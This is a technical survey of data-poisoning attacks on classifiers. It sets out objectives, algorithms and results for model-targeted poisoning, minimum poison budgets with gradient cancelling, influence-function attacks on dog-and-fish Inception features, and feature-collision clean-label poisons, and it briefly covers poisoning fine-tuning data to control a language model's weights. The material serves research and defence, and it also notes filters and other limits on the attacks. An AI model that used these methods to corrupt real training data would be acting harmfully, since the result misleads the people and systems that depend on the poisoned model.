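Each new example fits the target model much better than the current model, so training on it pulls the weights towards the target. Suya and colleagues proved that for a convex loss with suitable regularisation, the excess shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/T$, where $T$ is the number of poisons. Their bound is also smaller when the target model has low loss on the clean data. An attacker who wants 20% error should therefore look for a target model that makes those errors but otherwise fits the clean data well.

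By contrast, they say Mei and Zhu's attack gets stuck in poor local optima. Mei and Zhu had said that their SVM attack problem was convex, which would rule out poor local optima in that case. They also solved both versions of the lake-ice problem exactly. Only their logistic regression attack has no such guarantee.

Suya and colleagues tested their attack on a linear SVM and a logistic regression model, both trained on the Inception v3 features of 1,800 dog and fish images. Both models were 98.5% accurate before the attack.

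| Intended error | Poisons for the SVM | SVM accuracy | Poisons for logistic regression | Logistic regression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 89.8% | 62 | 89.0% |
| 20% | 89 | 82.0% | 120 | 80.7% |
| 30% | 169 | 71.7% | 181 | 72.5% |

For the SVM, Suya's group also calculated that any attack would need at least 15, 45 and 83 poisons to come equally close to the same final models. Their attack therefore uses at most about twice the minimum number of poisons for those models, although another model with the same error rate might need fewer.

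These budgets are small. Thirty-two poisons are 1.8% of the dog-and-fish training set. The same attack needed 5,458 poisons for 13,007 clean images, or 42%, to bring an SVM trained on the raw pixels of 1s and 7s down to about 90% accuracy. The gap is large, but the two tasks differ in more than the use of deep features, and 1s and 7s are unusually resistant to poisoning.

The dog-and-fish result is seriously limited as a model of a real attack because the attacker could choose any feature vectors as poisons and give them any labels. No one checked whether photographs could produce those vectors.

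### A minimum budget

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) derives the minimum amount of poisoned data needed to steer a classifier to chosen weights. An attacker can calculate this minimum without training anything. At the chosen weights, the gradient from the clean data would push the classifier away. The poisoned data must cancel it with an equal and opposite gradient, to which each poisoned point can contribute only a limited amount.

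For logistic loss, let $t=y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the chosen weights classify an example correctly. The component of the example's gradient along $w$, multiplied by the length of $w$, is

$$\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

This can be as large as the attacker likes when $t$ is very negative, but it never falls below about −0.28, a value it reaches at $t\approx1.28$. Let $m$ be the average of this quantity over the clean data. If $m$ is positive, the poisons must make up for it with negative contributions, so the ratio of poisons to clean examples must be at least

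$$\tau \approx \frac{m}{0.28}.$$

If $m$ is negative, there is no minimum ratio, as long as the poisons can be of any size.

Suppose the chosen weights give $t=2$ to every clean example they classify correctly and $t=-1$ to every example they misclassify. If they misclassify 10% of the examples, $m$ is negative and there is no minimum number of poisons. If they misclassify 50%, the attacker needs at least 88 poisons for every 100 clean examples, and if they misclassify all of them, the attacker needs at least 263.

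The threshold applies to one exact set of weights, so an attacker can sometimes reach the same error rate with fewer poisons. Dividing all the weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the number of poisons needed from 263 to 19. The poisons' features must then be ten times as large to reach $t\approx1.28$. If the poisons have to resemble normal data, the attacker may not be able to produce these smaller weights.

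Lu and colleagues then use an attack called gradient cancelling to find the poisons. With the chosen weights held fixed, it adjusts the poisons to minimise

$$\frac12\left\lVert\, g_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}} \right\rVert^2,$$

where the two $g$ terms are the average gradients on the clean data and on the poisons, and $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of poisons to clean examples. A value of zero means that the chosen weights satisfy the learner's condition $F=0$. Unlike Mei and Zhu's attacker, this one does not retrain the model at each step or invert a Hessian.

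One test of the attack used a logistic regression model that classified MNIST digits with 92.35% accuracy. Writing the chosen weights directly into the model lowered its accuracy by about 71 points. The estimated threshold for reaching those weights by poisoning was 115%, but the attack lowered accuracy by about 23 points with a 3% budget and about 64 points with a 10% budget. An attacker can therefore do most of the damage far below the threshold. Confining the poisons to the range of the clean data reduced the loss at the 3% budget to about 11 points.

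In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the same bound to targeted attacks. They take a model trained on clean data and move its weights along the gradient of the loss on one test input, labelled with the attacker's chosen class, until the prediction changes. The distance moved and the threshold for the new weights give two estimates of how hard that input is to attack.

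For a two-class linear head, this gradient points along the target's own feature vector, so the step leads straight to the nearest weights that put the target on the boundary. They lie at a distance of

$$\frac{|s|}{\sqrt{\lVert f(x)\rVert^2+1}},$$

where $s$ is the target's original score and the 1 comes from the offset.

Xu and colleagues ran their main test on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. For each true class, they compared the easiest wrong label to induce with the hardest. The threshold ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten classes, but the spread between images was usually larger than the difference between the two labels. The threshold is therefore better as a rough guide than as a prediction for a particular image.

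### From feature vectors back to images

The attacks on dogs and fish used poisons that might not correspond to any image. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, by Lu, Matthew Yang, Kamath and Yu, addresses this problem. The researchers poisoned linear heads for CIFAR-10 in two settings. In the first, they had pre-trained the extractor on the same CIFAR-10 images without labels. It produced 512 features, and the clean head was 89.71% accurate. In the second, a transfer setting, the extractor had been pre-trained on ImageNet. It produced 2,048 features, and the clean head was 93.03% accurate.

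The researchers first applied gradient cancelling to the pixels, differentiating through the frozen extractor. With 1,500 poisons (a 3% budget), accuracy fell by 29.54 points in the first setting and 39.35 points in the transfer setting. But the poisons were meaningless noise, with pixel values about 100 and 290 times as large as those of normal images. When they limited the pixel values and penalised differences from a real image, accuracy fell by only 2.50 and 4.40 points.

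They then divided the attack into three stages:

1. **Choose the head's weights.** The attacker starts from the clean head and moves its weights a set distance in a direction that increases the loss.
2. **Find poisoned features.** The attacker uses gradient cancelling to find feature vectors that would make the learner arrive at those weights. The extractor plays no part in this stage.
3. **Turn the features into images.** The attacker looks for an image $x$ with almost the same features as the poisoned vector $z$, but which still resembles a real image $x_0$.

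The more successful version of the third stage, called feature matching, minimises

$$\frac12\lVert f(x)-z\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2.$$

The researchers adapted it from the feature collision attack of Shafahi's group, replacing the features of a chosen test image with $z$. For each $z$, they picked the image $x_0$ whose features were closest to $z$ and gave the poison the same label as $x_0$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the poison closer to $x_0$.

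They also tried training a decoder, a second network that reconstructs images from features. A plain decoder produced blurry images. Adding connections that pass on details from the original image made the images look good, but those details largely overrode the poisoned features.

The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, after each stage with a 3% budget. It also includes TGDA, an attack that uses the same implicit gradient as Mei and Zhu but is designed to raise the validation loss rather than reach chosen weights.

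| Attack | Same data set | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: chosen weights written into the head | 36.71 | 43.50 |
| Stage 2: poisoned features added directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Stage 3: images from the decoder | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Stage 3: images from feature matching, $\beta=0.25$ | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Gradient cancelling on pixels, constrained | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| TGDA on pixels, constrained | 2.19 | 3.32 |

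Almost all the loss of effectiveness comes in the third stage. An attacker who could submit feature vectors directly would need only 1,500 of them to reproduce the chosen weights' effect nearly exactly, and those vectors are only slightly larger than normal ones. The linear head itself therefore offers very little resistance, and its protection comes from the difficulty of finding acceptable images that produce the required features.

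The 21.53-point drop in the transfer setting is misleading because two-thirds of it came from 181 of the 1,500 poisons (about 12%), which had abnormally large pixel values. Removing them reduced the drop to 7.21 points. Relaxing the constraint to $\beta=0.1$ raised the initial drop to 33.45 points, but only 6.65 points remained after the same filtering. A simple check of pixel values therefore removes most of the damage in this experiment.

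The remaining effect was similar with other extractors. After the abnormal poisons were removed, accuracy fell by 6.33 points with a vision transformer and by 7.05 with the image half of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. The drop was larger on PatchCamelyon, a two-class task of finding cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes, which look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet. Adding 150 poisons among 5,000 training images lowered accuracy by 15.33 points, from 79.12%. The researchers suggest that heads are easier to poison when the new task is very different from the extractor's original training data. One medical data set is weak evidence for this, but it would matter if true, because frozen extractors are popular for such tasks.

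The researchers call all these poisons clean-label because each keeps the label of the real image it started from. This is a weaker standard than requiring people to agree with the label. Nobody could confirm the label of the unconstrained noise, and the researchers say that even with feature matching, people could easily spot the poisons made with $\beta=0.1$ in the first setting.

### Differentiating through the training run

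The implicit gradient requires the model to have reached an optimum. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by differentiating through every step of training. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the method saves only some of them and repeats parts of the training run to recover the rest. The gradients are exact, but for ordinary training procedures they are often infinite or useless for optimisation, so the researchers had to modify training to make its results respond more smoothly to changes in the data.

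They used this method to lower a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while gradient cancelling lowered it only to 91%. The gradient cancelling result is surprising because Lu's group had reported a drop of 13.73 points on CIFAR-10 with a 3% budget. Lu's group did not confine their poisons to normal pixel values in that test, which may explain part of the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues trained the whole network, so their result does not directly measure the risk to a linear head. For a head trained to convergence, the implicit gradient already gives the exact derivative with much less computation. Even with a more accurate gradient, the attacker would still have to find suitable images.

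In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) show how precisely training data can control a model's weights when the attacker's usual constraints are absent. They trained a text generator to write fine-tuning examples for a language model, rewarding the generator according to how each example affected the trained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on those examples made the weights of the language model's last layer form a QR code.

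## Influence functions and nearly invisible changes to training images

Mei and Zhu's attacker has to choose a full set of weights before looking for data that produce them. An attacker who only wants one photograph misclassified can skip that step and optimize the loss on that photograph directly. Koh and Liang derived the gradient for this in 2017, although their main purpose was to trace a classifier's predictions back to the training examples most responsible for them. To do this, they asked how a prediction would change if one training example were missing or slightly different.

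Retraining the classifier after each change to a training image would show how that change affects its predictions, but this takes too long. Influence functions can estimate the effect without retraining. Statisticians have used them since the 1970s to estimate how much a fitted model depends on a single data point.

### Giving one example more weight

Write $z=(x,y)$ for a training example and $L(z,\theta)$ for its loss, with any regularisation included. The learner minimises the average loss over $n$ examples. Now suppose it gives one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

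$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

The implicit derivative that Mei and Zhu used, taken with respect to $\epsilon$ instead of an input, gives the influence of $z$ on the parameters:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so multiplying the influence by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of removal without retraining.

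The attacker cares about the loss on a target $z_t=(x_t,y_t)$. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on that loss is

$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_t,\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand gradient measures how strongly the training example pulls on the weights, and in which direction. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the weights, which is large in directions where moving them barely raises the loss on the other training examples. The left-hand gradient measures how much the target's loss changes when the weights move.

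For a logistic head without an offset, the formula becomes

$$-\,y_t\,y\;p_t\,p\;\, f(x_t)^\top H^{-1} f(x),$$

where $p$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities that the head gives to the wrong label for the training example and the target. As in Mei and Zhu's attack, an example that the head already classifies confidently has little effect.

The inverse Hessian makes a training image's influence quite different from its resemblance to the test image. Koh and Liang showed this with logistic regression on the pixels of 1s and 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without $H^{-1}$ every training 7 would appear to help the model recognise a test 7, and every 1 would appear to hurt. With $H^{-1}$, many training 7s were harmful. Influence also differed from resemblance with deep features, where some of the images that most helped the Inception classifier to recognise a particular fish were photographs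 of dogs.

### Changing the example itself

An attacker can also replace $z$ with an altered version $z_\delta=(x+\delta,\,y)$. In terms of weights, this moves $1/n$ of the total weight from $z$ to $z_\delta$, so the estimated change in the parameters is

$$-\frac1n H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta,\hat\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big).$$

The alteration does not have to be small, and a similar formula covers a switched label or a replaced word. Koh and Liang cite this as an advantage over earlier methods, but they did not test attacks on discrete data.

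If the input is continuous and $\delta$ is small, the difference between the two gradients is approximately $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\,\delta$. This matrix of mixed derivatives describes how the example's pull on the weights changes as its input changes. The target's loss then changes by about

$$-\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta L(z_t,\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta.$$

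Everything to the left of $\delta$ is the gradient that the attacker wants, with one number for each pixel. (Koh and Liang leave out the $1/n$ where they define this quantity and restore it later. It makes no difference to their attack, which uses only the signs.)

### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Building and inverting $H$ takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations for $n$ examples and $p$ weights (here $p$ is a count, not a probability). That is manageable for a linear head but not for a whole network, and Koh and Liang wanted a method that worked for both.

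They never need $H^{-1}$ itself, only the vector $v=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_t,\hat\theta)$, and they can find it by repeatedly multiplying $H$ by a vector. Such a product does not require the matrix. For a logistic head,

$$Hu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,\big(f(x_i)\cdot u\big)\,f(x_i) + \frac{\mu}{n}\,u,$$

so each training image costs one dot product and one rescaling of its feature vector. For other models, $Hu$ is the gradient of the single number $\nabla_\theta L\cdot u$, which standard software computes in about the time of an ordinary gradient.

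One way to get from these products to $v$ is the conjugate gradient method. It searches for the vector $u$ that minimises

$$\frac12 u^\top H u - u^\top\nabla_\theta L(z_t,\hat\theta).$$

At the minimum, $Hu=\nabla_\theta L(z_t,\hat\theta)$, so $u$ is the required $v$. Finding it exactly can take as many steps as there are weights, but far fewer steps usually give a good approximation. However, each step requires a pass through the whole training set.

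A stochastic method is faster. It starts from $v_0=\nabla_\theta L(z_t,\hat\theta)$ and repeats

$$v_j = v_0 + (I-H_j)\,v_{j-1},$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian for one randomly chosen training example. If $H$ were just the number 0.5 and $v_0$ were 1, the successive values would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. The method requires the loss to be scaled so that no Hessian is larger than 1. On MNIST with 55,000 training images, ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate results, so the method worked without looking at every image. Even a single repeat identified the most influential ones.

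The attacker solves for $v$ once per target and can then reuse it for every training image.

### From the target's loss to the pixels

In frozen-feature training, the weights $\theta$ belong only to the head, but the attacker edits pixels on the other side of the network. The chain rule connects the two in two stages. The attacker first works out how the target's loss would respond to a change in the training image's features. For a logistic head, again without the offset, that gradient is

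$$g = \frac1n\Big[\,p\,y\,v - p(1-p)\,\big(f(x)\cdot v\big)\,w\,\Big].$$

The corresponding gradient with respect to the pixels is $J_f(x)^\top g$, where $J_f(x)$ is the same matrix of derivatives as before. The attacker can compute this product without writing out the huge matrix by using backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training. The attacker starts it at the feature layer with $g$ and runs it back to the image.

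The victim never changes the extractor's weights, so $f$ is the same before and after the attack, and retraining affects only $v$, $w$ and $p$. The Hessian is small because it covers only the head's parameters.

Mei and Zhu's attacker uses the same formula for $g$, apart from the factor $1/n$, which comes from averaging the loss instead of summing it. The only real difference is in the equation for $v$. Mei and Zhu solve $Hv=w-w^*$ because they want particular weights, whereas here the right-hand side is the gradient of the target's loss. Biggio's group follow the gradient of a loss summed over many validation examples. Koh and Liang describe their attack as mathematically equivalent to the earlier ones, and say that for continuous data, starting from the conditions that hold at the learner's optimum gives the same result as starting from reweighting an example.

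The equivalence needs some care for an SVM, because the hinge loss has no second derivative at its corner and a second derivative of zero everywhere else. If the attacker sets the missing derivative to zero, $H$ contains nothing but the regulariser, and the influence formula omits the readjustment of the margin support vectors, just as Mei and Zhu's SVM formula does. Koh and Liang found that such estimates considerably exaggerated the effect of removing a training image. They fixed this by computing influence with a slightly rounded hinge,

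$$t\,\log\!\big(1+e^{(1-ys)/t}\big),$$

while leaving the trained SVM as it was. With $t=0.001$, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.95, and with $t=0.1$ it was still 0.91.

Earlier attacks had already used the gradient. Koh and Liang were the first of these researchers to compute it through a deep network, keep the changes too small to see, and target a single test image. They believed they were the first to show that visually indistinguishable changes to training images could poison an otherwise accurate neural network.

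### The dog-and-fish experiment

The victim model was a logistic head trained on Inception v3 features of 900 dog images and 900 fish images from ImageNet. Before any attack, it classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Each of those 591 images was then the target of a separate attack on its own copy of the training set.

The attacker starts from an existing training image, keeps its label, and repeats

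$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(J_f(x)^\top g)\big)$$

for 100 steps, with $\alpha=0.02$. Taking the sign moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the target's loss. After each step the attacker retrains the head and recomputes the gradient.

The projection $\Pi$ keeps the change invisible to a person. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255 (8 bits), but the network also accepts values in between. The projection allows only changes so small that rounding to 8 bits restores the original image exactly.

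Altering one training image out of 1,800 was enough to flip the prediction for 335 of the 591 targets, or 57%. Altering two images was enough for 77% of the targets, and altering ten (about 0.6% of the training set) was enough for all but one. A failure means only that 100 steps of gradient ascent did not find a suitable change, so more targets could be vulnerable.

One altered image can also affect several targets. Koh and Liang collected 30 photographs of the first author's dog, in various poses and against various backgrounds, and altered a single training image to raise the average loss over all of them. This flipped the model's predictions on 16 of the 30.

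These figures apply to an attacker with full knowledge of the victim's training. The researchers also tested only one pair of classes, dogs and fish, which they chose because the two look so different.

Saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round every pixel value back to the original and erase the poison. The attack therefore works only if the attacker can deliver pixel values at a higher precision, for example as an array of decimal numbers. An attacker who left images on the web for others to collect would usually need to change pixel values by at least one whole brightness level. Such changes are still hard to see, but this experiment did not measure their effect.

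### Why such small changes work

Koh and Liang made three observations about the successful attacks, and the formula for $g$ accounts for much of what they saw.

The altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class in pixel space, but by about the corresponding average distance in feature space. The images therefore look the same to a person, but the head trains on very different vectors. Koh and Liang noted that someone who examined the features might therefore detect the attack.

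The altered images also moved in directions where the training data vary little, because $H^{-1}$ amplifies those directions. The head has 2,048 weights and only 1,800 training images, so there are at least 248 independent directions in which the weights could move without changing the score of any clean training image. Only the regulariser opposes this. If a poisoned image has features that extend in one of these directions, it can move the weights that way with almost no effect on how well the head fits the other training images, and the prediction changes for any target whose features extend in the same direction. Koh and Liang call this overfitting and expect the attack to become harder as the number of training images grows, but they did not test this.

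Finally, ambiguous or mislabelled images were the most effective to alter. The image that flipped 16 photographs contained both a dog and a fish. The head gave it a confidence of only 77%, the lowest in the training set, and the next lowest was 90%. Both terms of $g$ contain $p$, and the wrong-label probability was 0.23 for this image and 0.10 for the next, so its first term was 2.3 times as large for the same $v$. A data set with a few confusing pictures may be easier to poison than a clean one of the same size, although the experiment did not compare the two.

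### How accurate the estimates are for a linear head

Koh and Liang retrained the head after every step, so the 57% is the share of predictions that actually flipped, and errors in the influence estimates cannot have inflated it. But an attacker with a poor gradient would still waste steps or miss possible attacks, and many other uses of influence functions rely on the estimates alone.

Early tests on linear models suggested that influence functions are accurate. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on the ten-class MNIST task, chose a test image it misclassified, and removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, retraining each time. The actual changes in the test image's loss closely matched the predicted changes. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) likewise found very small discrepancies for regularised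 logistic regression on two medical data sets.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removing training images from the same dog-and-fish data. They trained a mildly regularised logistic head on the same kind of Inception v3 features, removed sets of between 0.1% and 5% of the training images, and compared the predicted effects with those measured by retraining. The predictions became accurate only with strong regularisation.

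Fitting a line through the origin shows why influence functions can underestimate the effect of removing a point. The training points $(1,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$ give a least-squares slope of 1.67. Removing the third point lowers the slope to 1, a change of −0.67, but the influence estimate is only −0.22. The estimate uses the Hessian of the full data set, which is $1+1+4=6$. Removing the third point reduces the Hessian to 2, so the actual change is three times the estimate.

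Statisticians call the point's share of the Hessian its leverage, here $h=4/6$. Dividing the estimate by $1-h$ gives −0.67, the correct answer. Rubinstein and Hopkins apply the same correction to logistic regression, where

$$h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\, f(x_i)^\top H^{-1} f(x_i),$$

with $H$ now the Hessian of the summed loss. The correction is exact for least squares and only approximate for a logistic head, but it matched retraining well on the dog-and-fish data and four other tasks.

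Leverage is usually negligible when there are many more examples than weights. Koh and Liang's MNIST check had 55,000 images for 7,840 weights, about seven per weight. The dog-and-fish head has fewer than one image per weight, as do many classifiers that people build on frozen features because they have few labels. The estimates would still rank examples correctly if all examples had the same leverage, but the ranking was wrong on one task, telling cats from dogs with another network's features.

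This problem affects estimates for removing training examples more than estimates for slightly altering them. Estimating the effect of a removal means extrapolating from an infinitesimal change in an example's weight to removing it entirely. For small changes to the pixels, the gradient is the exact derivative of the retrained model's loss on the target, provided the model is a regularised logistic head at its optimum. The gradient becomes inaccurate only as the image moves, and the attacker can limit this error by recomputing it after each retraining.

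### Deep networks are a different matter

When every layer is trained, the loss is no longer convex and the theory behind the formula no longer applies. Koh and Liang argued that the estimates are still useful. They tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. After adding a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, they found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for the 100 most influential images.

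In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this result extends to larger networks and found that it mostly doesn't. On MNIST, they compared the predicted and actual rankings of the 40 most influential images for the test image with the highest loss. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a small network like Koh and Liang's and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it was below 0.15.

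The rank correlation also depended on the target and the training settings. With the small network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. With a tiny flower-classification network, it fell from 0.97 to 0.51 when Basu and colleagues trained without weight decay, a form of regularisation.

The apparent failure may come partly from the retraining used as the correct answer. In the ImageNet experiment, training for two more passes through the full dataset changed the loss on one test image by 0.68. Such drift could easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million images.

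Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the estimate and retraining. A network retrained from its original random weights may settle in a different optimum from one that continues from the trained weights. The damping term keeps the estimate close to the current weights. Retraining also continues the unfinished training of the original network. The linear approximation and the approximate solution for $v$ contributed much less to the mismatch.

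Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately approximate a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how a network would change if it started from its current weights and unlearned one example while staying close to those weights and to its current predictions on the other data. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss on MNIST, under three definitions of the actual change.

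| Network | Retraining from the original random start | Continuing from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual numbers in the first two columns are probably noisy, because the researchers deleted only 20 randomly chosen examples per network, and most of these would have had little effect. The contrast with the last column is still very clear.

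Bae and colleagues suggest that the proximal response is good enough for many purposes, including poisoning. That seems optimistic when the victim trains a whole network from scratch, because the attack has to still work after the kind of retraining that the estimates fail to predict. A regularised linear head avoids this problem because it has a single optimum, which the victim reaches from any starting point, and its Hessian needs no damping. The depth of Inception v3 doesn't matter either, because the Hessian includes none of its weights.

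Later work on language models has largely accepted this narrower reading. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, lists the gap between the proximal response and true retraining among its limitations. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled subsets of data. The examples influence methods selected were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were looking for.

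An imprecise estimate of influence can still guide an attack on a whole network. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used Koh and Liang's formula for altered inputs, with an approximation to the Hessian that takes less computation. They trained a small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each attack, they altered the 100 training images that their estimates singled out, then trained again to make the network assign a chosen class to a test image. They ran 2,000 attacks, one for each pairing of 200 test images with the ten classes. The chosen class became more probable in every attack, and it was the network's top prediction in 37% of cases, compared with 10% before.

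The 10% follows from the design, because exactly one of the ten classes is the top prediction for any image. Among the pairs where the network did not already predict the chosen class, roughly 30% of the attacks succeeded. Rosser and colleagues reran only the last of ten training passes through the data, starting from the network's existing weights. Their result therefore supports Bae's account, but it does not show how many of the attacks would work on a victim who trains the network from scratch.

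## Feature collision

Koh and Liang's attacker needs the victim's training data, because the Hessian and the repeated retraining both depend on it. In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues described an attack that needs only the feature extractor. The attacker makes an image that looks like a base image but has nearly the same deep features as the target, then waits for someone to label it and add it to a training set.

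An attacker who controlled the labels could add the target to the training set, labelled as the base class, and let the head memorise it. An honest annotator would correct that label. Feature collision has almost the same effect, but uses a poison whose label the annotator would accept. This works because the head receives only features, and the poison's features are nearly identical to the target's.

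### The objective and the algorithm

Let $x_t$ be the target and $x_b$ the base image. The poison $x_p$ is the image that solves

$$x_p = \arg\min_x\; \lVert f(x)-f(x_t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2.$$

The feature-distance term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space, and the image-distance term keeps it looking like the base image, as in feature matching. The formula doesn't include the head's weights or the training data, so the attacker doesn't have to solve a bilevel optimization problem.

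Both terms can plausibly be small at once because an image has many more pixel values than features. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 pixel values, whereas Inception v3 outputs 2,048 features. The attacker can therefore spread many tiny changes across the image, and the highly non-linear extractor can turn them into a large movement in feature space.

The algorithm starts from the base image and alternates two steps. The forward step is ordinary gradient descent on the feature distance, with step size $\lambda$:

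$$\hat x_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda\,\nabla_x \lVert f(x_{i-1})-f(x_t)\rVert^2.$$

The backward step then averages the result with the base image:

$$x_i = \frac{\hat x_i + \lambda\beta\, x_b}{1+\lambda\beta}.$$

Suppose a pixel in the base image has the value 100, the first forward step raises it to 110, and $\lambda\beta=0.25$. The backward step returns it to 108. Only the forward step requires backpropagation through the extractor. (The backward step as printed minimises the objective with $\beta/2$ in place of $\beta$. This makes no practical difference, because the attacker tunes $\beta$ until the poison looks realistic.)

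Many later attacks replace the image-distance penalty with a hard limit. They minimise the feature distance alone and, after every step, clip each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its value in the base image.

### Why the target changes class

A head trained on clean data would assign the poison to the target's class, because the poison's features lie in that class's region. The poison is labeled as the base class, so its loss starts out large and it strongly influences the boundary. If the head is flexible enough, retraining moves the boundary until the poison is on the base side. The target is not in the training set, so no loss term keeps it in its own class, and it usually ends up on the base side too.

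A two-dimensional example shows how the boundary moves. A linear SVM is trained on one base-class point at $(2,0)$ and one point of the target's class at $(-2,0)$, with $C$ large enough to fit every training point. Positive scores indicate the base class. The clean boundary is vertical, with $w=(0.5,0)$ and $b=0$, and a target at $(-2,1.8)$ gets a score of −1. The attacker then adds a poison at $(-2,2)$ with the base label. Retraining gives $w=(0.5,1)$, which turns the boundary by 63 degrees and raises the target's score to 0.8, so the target is classified as the base class.

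The attack can fail if the training data contain another image of the target's class nearby. With an extra point of that class at $(-2,1.7)$, the SVM has to place its boundary in the narrow gap between that point and the poison. The target's score is then −0.33, so the SVM still assigns it to its own class even though the poison is only 0.2 away.

Shafahi and colleagues compare the effect to adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarially altered inputs correctly. The poison is a base-class image altered to resemble the target in feature space. As the head learns to classify the poison as the base class, it also starts to assign the real target to that class.

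### A condition that guarantees the flip

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* states in words that the attack succeeds if the feature distance between the poison and the target is smaller than the poison's margin. The derivation that follows is original to this report.

Let $w$ and $b$ belong to the head after it has been retrained on the poisoned data, and let $s(x)=w\cdot f(x)+b$ be positive for the base class. The scores of the target and the poison differ only through their features:

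$$s(x_t) = s(x_p) - w\cdot\big(f(x_p)-f(x_t)\big).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$s(x_t) \;\ge\; s(x_p) - \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert f(x_p)-f(x_t)\rVert.$$

The target therefore receives the base label whenever

$$\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert f(x_p)-f(x_t)\rVert < s(x_p).$$

Dividing the inequality by $\lVert w\rVert$ shows that the poison must be closer to the target than to the decision boundary. With more than two classes, the same inequality must hold for each rival class $j$, with $w_{\text{base}}-w_j$ replacing $w$ and the difference between the base-class and class-$j$ scores replacing $s(x_p)$.

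For example, if $\lVert w\rVert=0.5$ and the feature distance is 3, the guarantee holds only when the poison's score is above 1.5. For a logistic head, a score of 1.5 corresponds to about 82% confidence in the poison's label. If the poison's score is 5, the target's score is at least 3.5, which corresponds to at least 97% confidence in the wrong class.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because only the component of the feature difference along $w$ changes the score, and in 2,048 dimensions most of the difference may lie in other directions. The attacker also cannot check the condition exactly without the victim's data, because $w$ and $s(x_p)$ depend on the retrained head.

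The inequality also limits the guarantee. If the head correctly classifies a training image of the target's class at distance $D$ from the poison, then $s(x_p)$ must be less than $\lVert w\rVert D$. The guarantee can therefore hold only if the target is closer to the poison than that training image is. In the failed SVM example, $\lVert w\rVert$ had grown to 7.45, so a distance of 0.2 gave a product of 1.49, more than the poison's score of 1.

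### One poison against Inception v3

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish classifier. After they removed test images that also appeared in the training set, 698 dogs and 401 fish remained. Each of these 1,099 images served as the target once. Each attack used a base image from the opposite class and added a single poison to the 1,800 clean images.

They ran the algorithm for at most 1,000 iterations, stopping early if the feature distance fell below 3. They chose that threshold because it was the smallest distance between any two training images, so a poison that reached it was unusually close to its target. They set $\beta=0.25\cdot 2048^2/d^2$, where $d$ is the dimensionality of the base image, so larger images get a weaker penalty. These images did need fewer iterations. They then trained a new head from random weights for 100 passes through the data.

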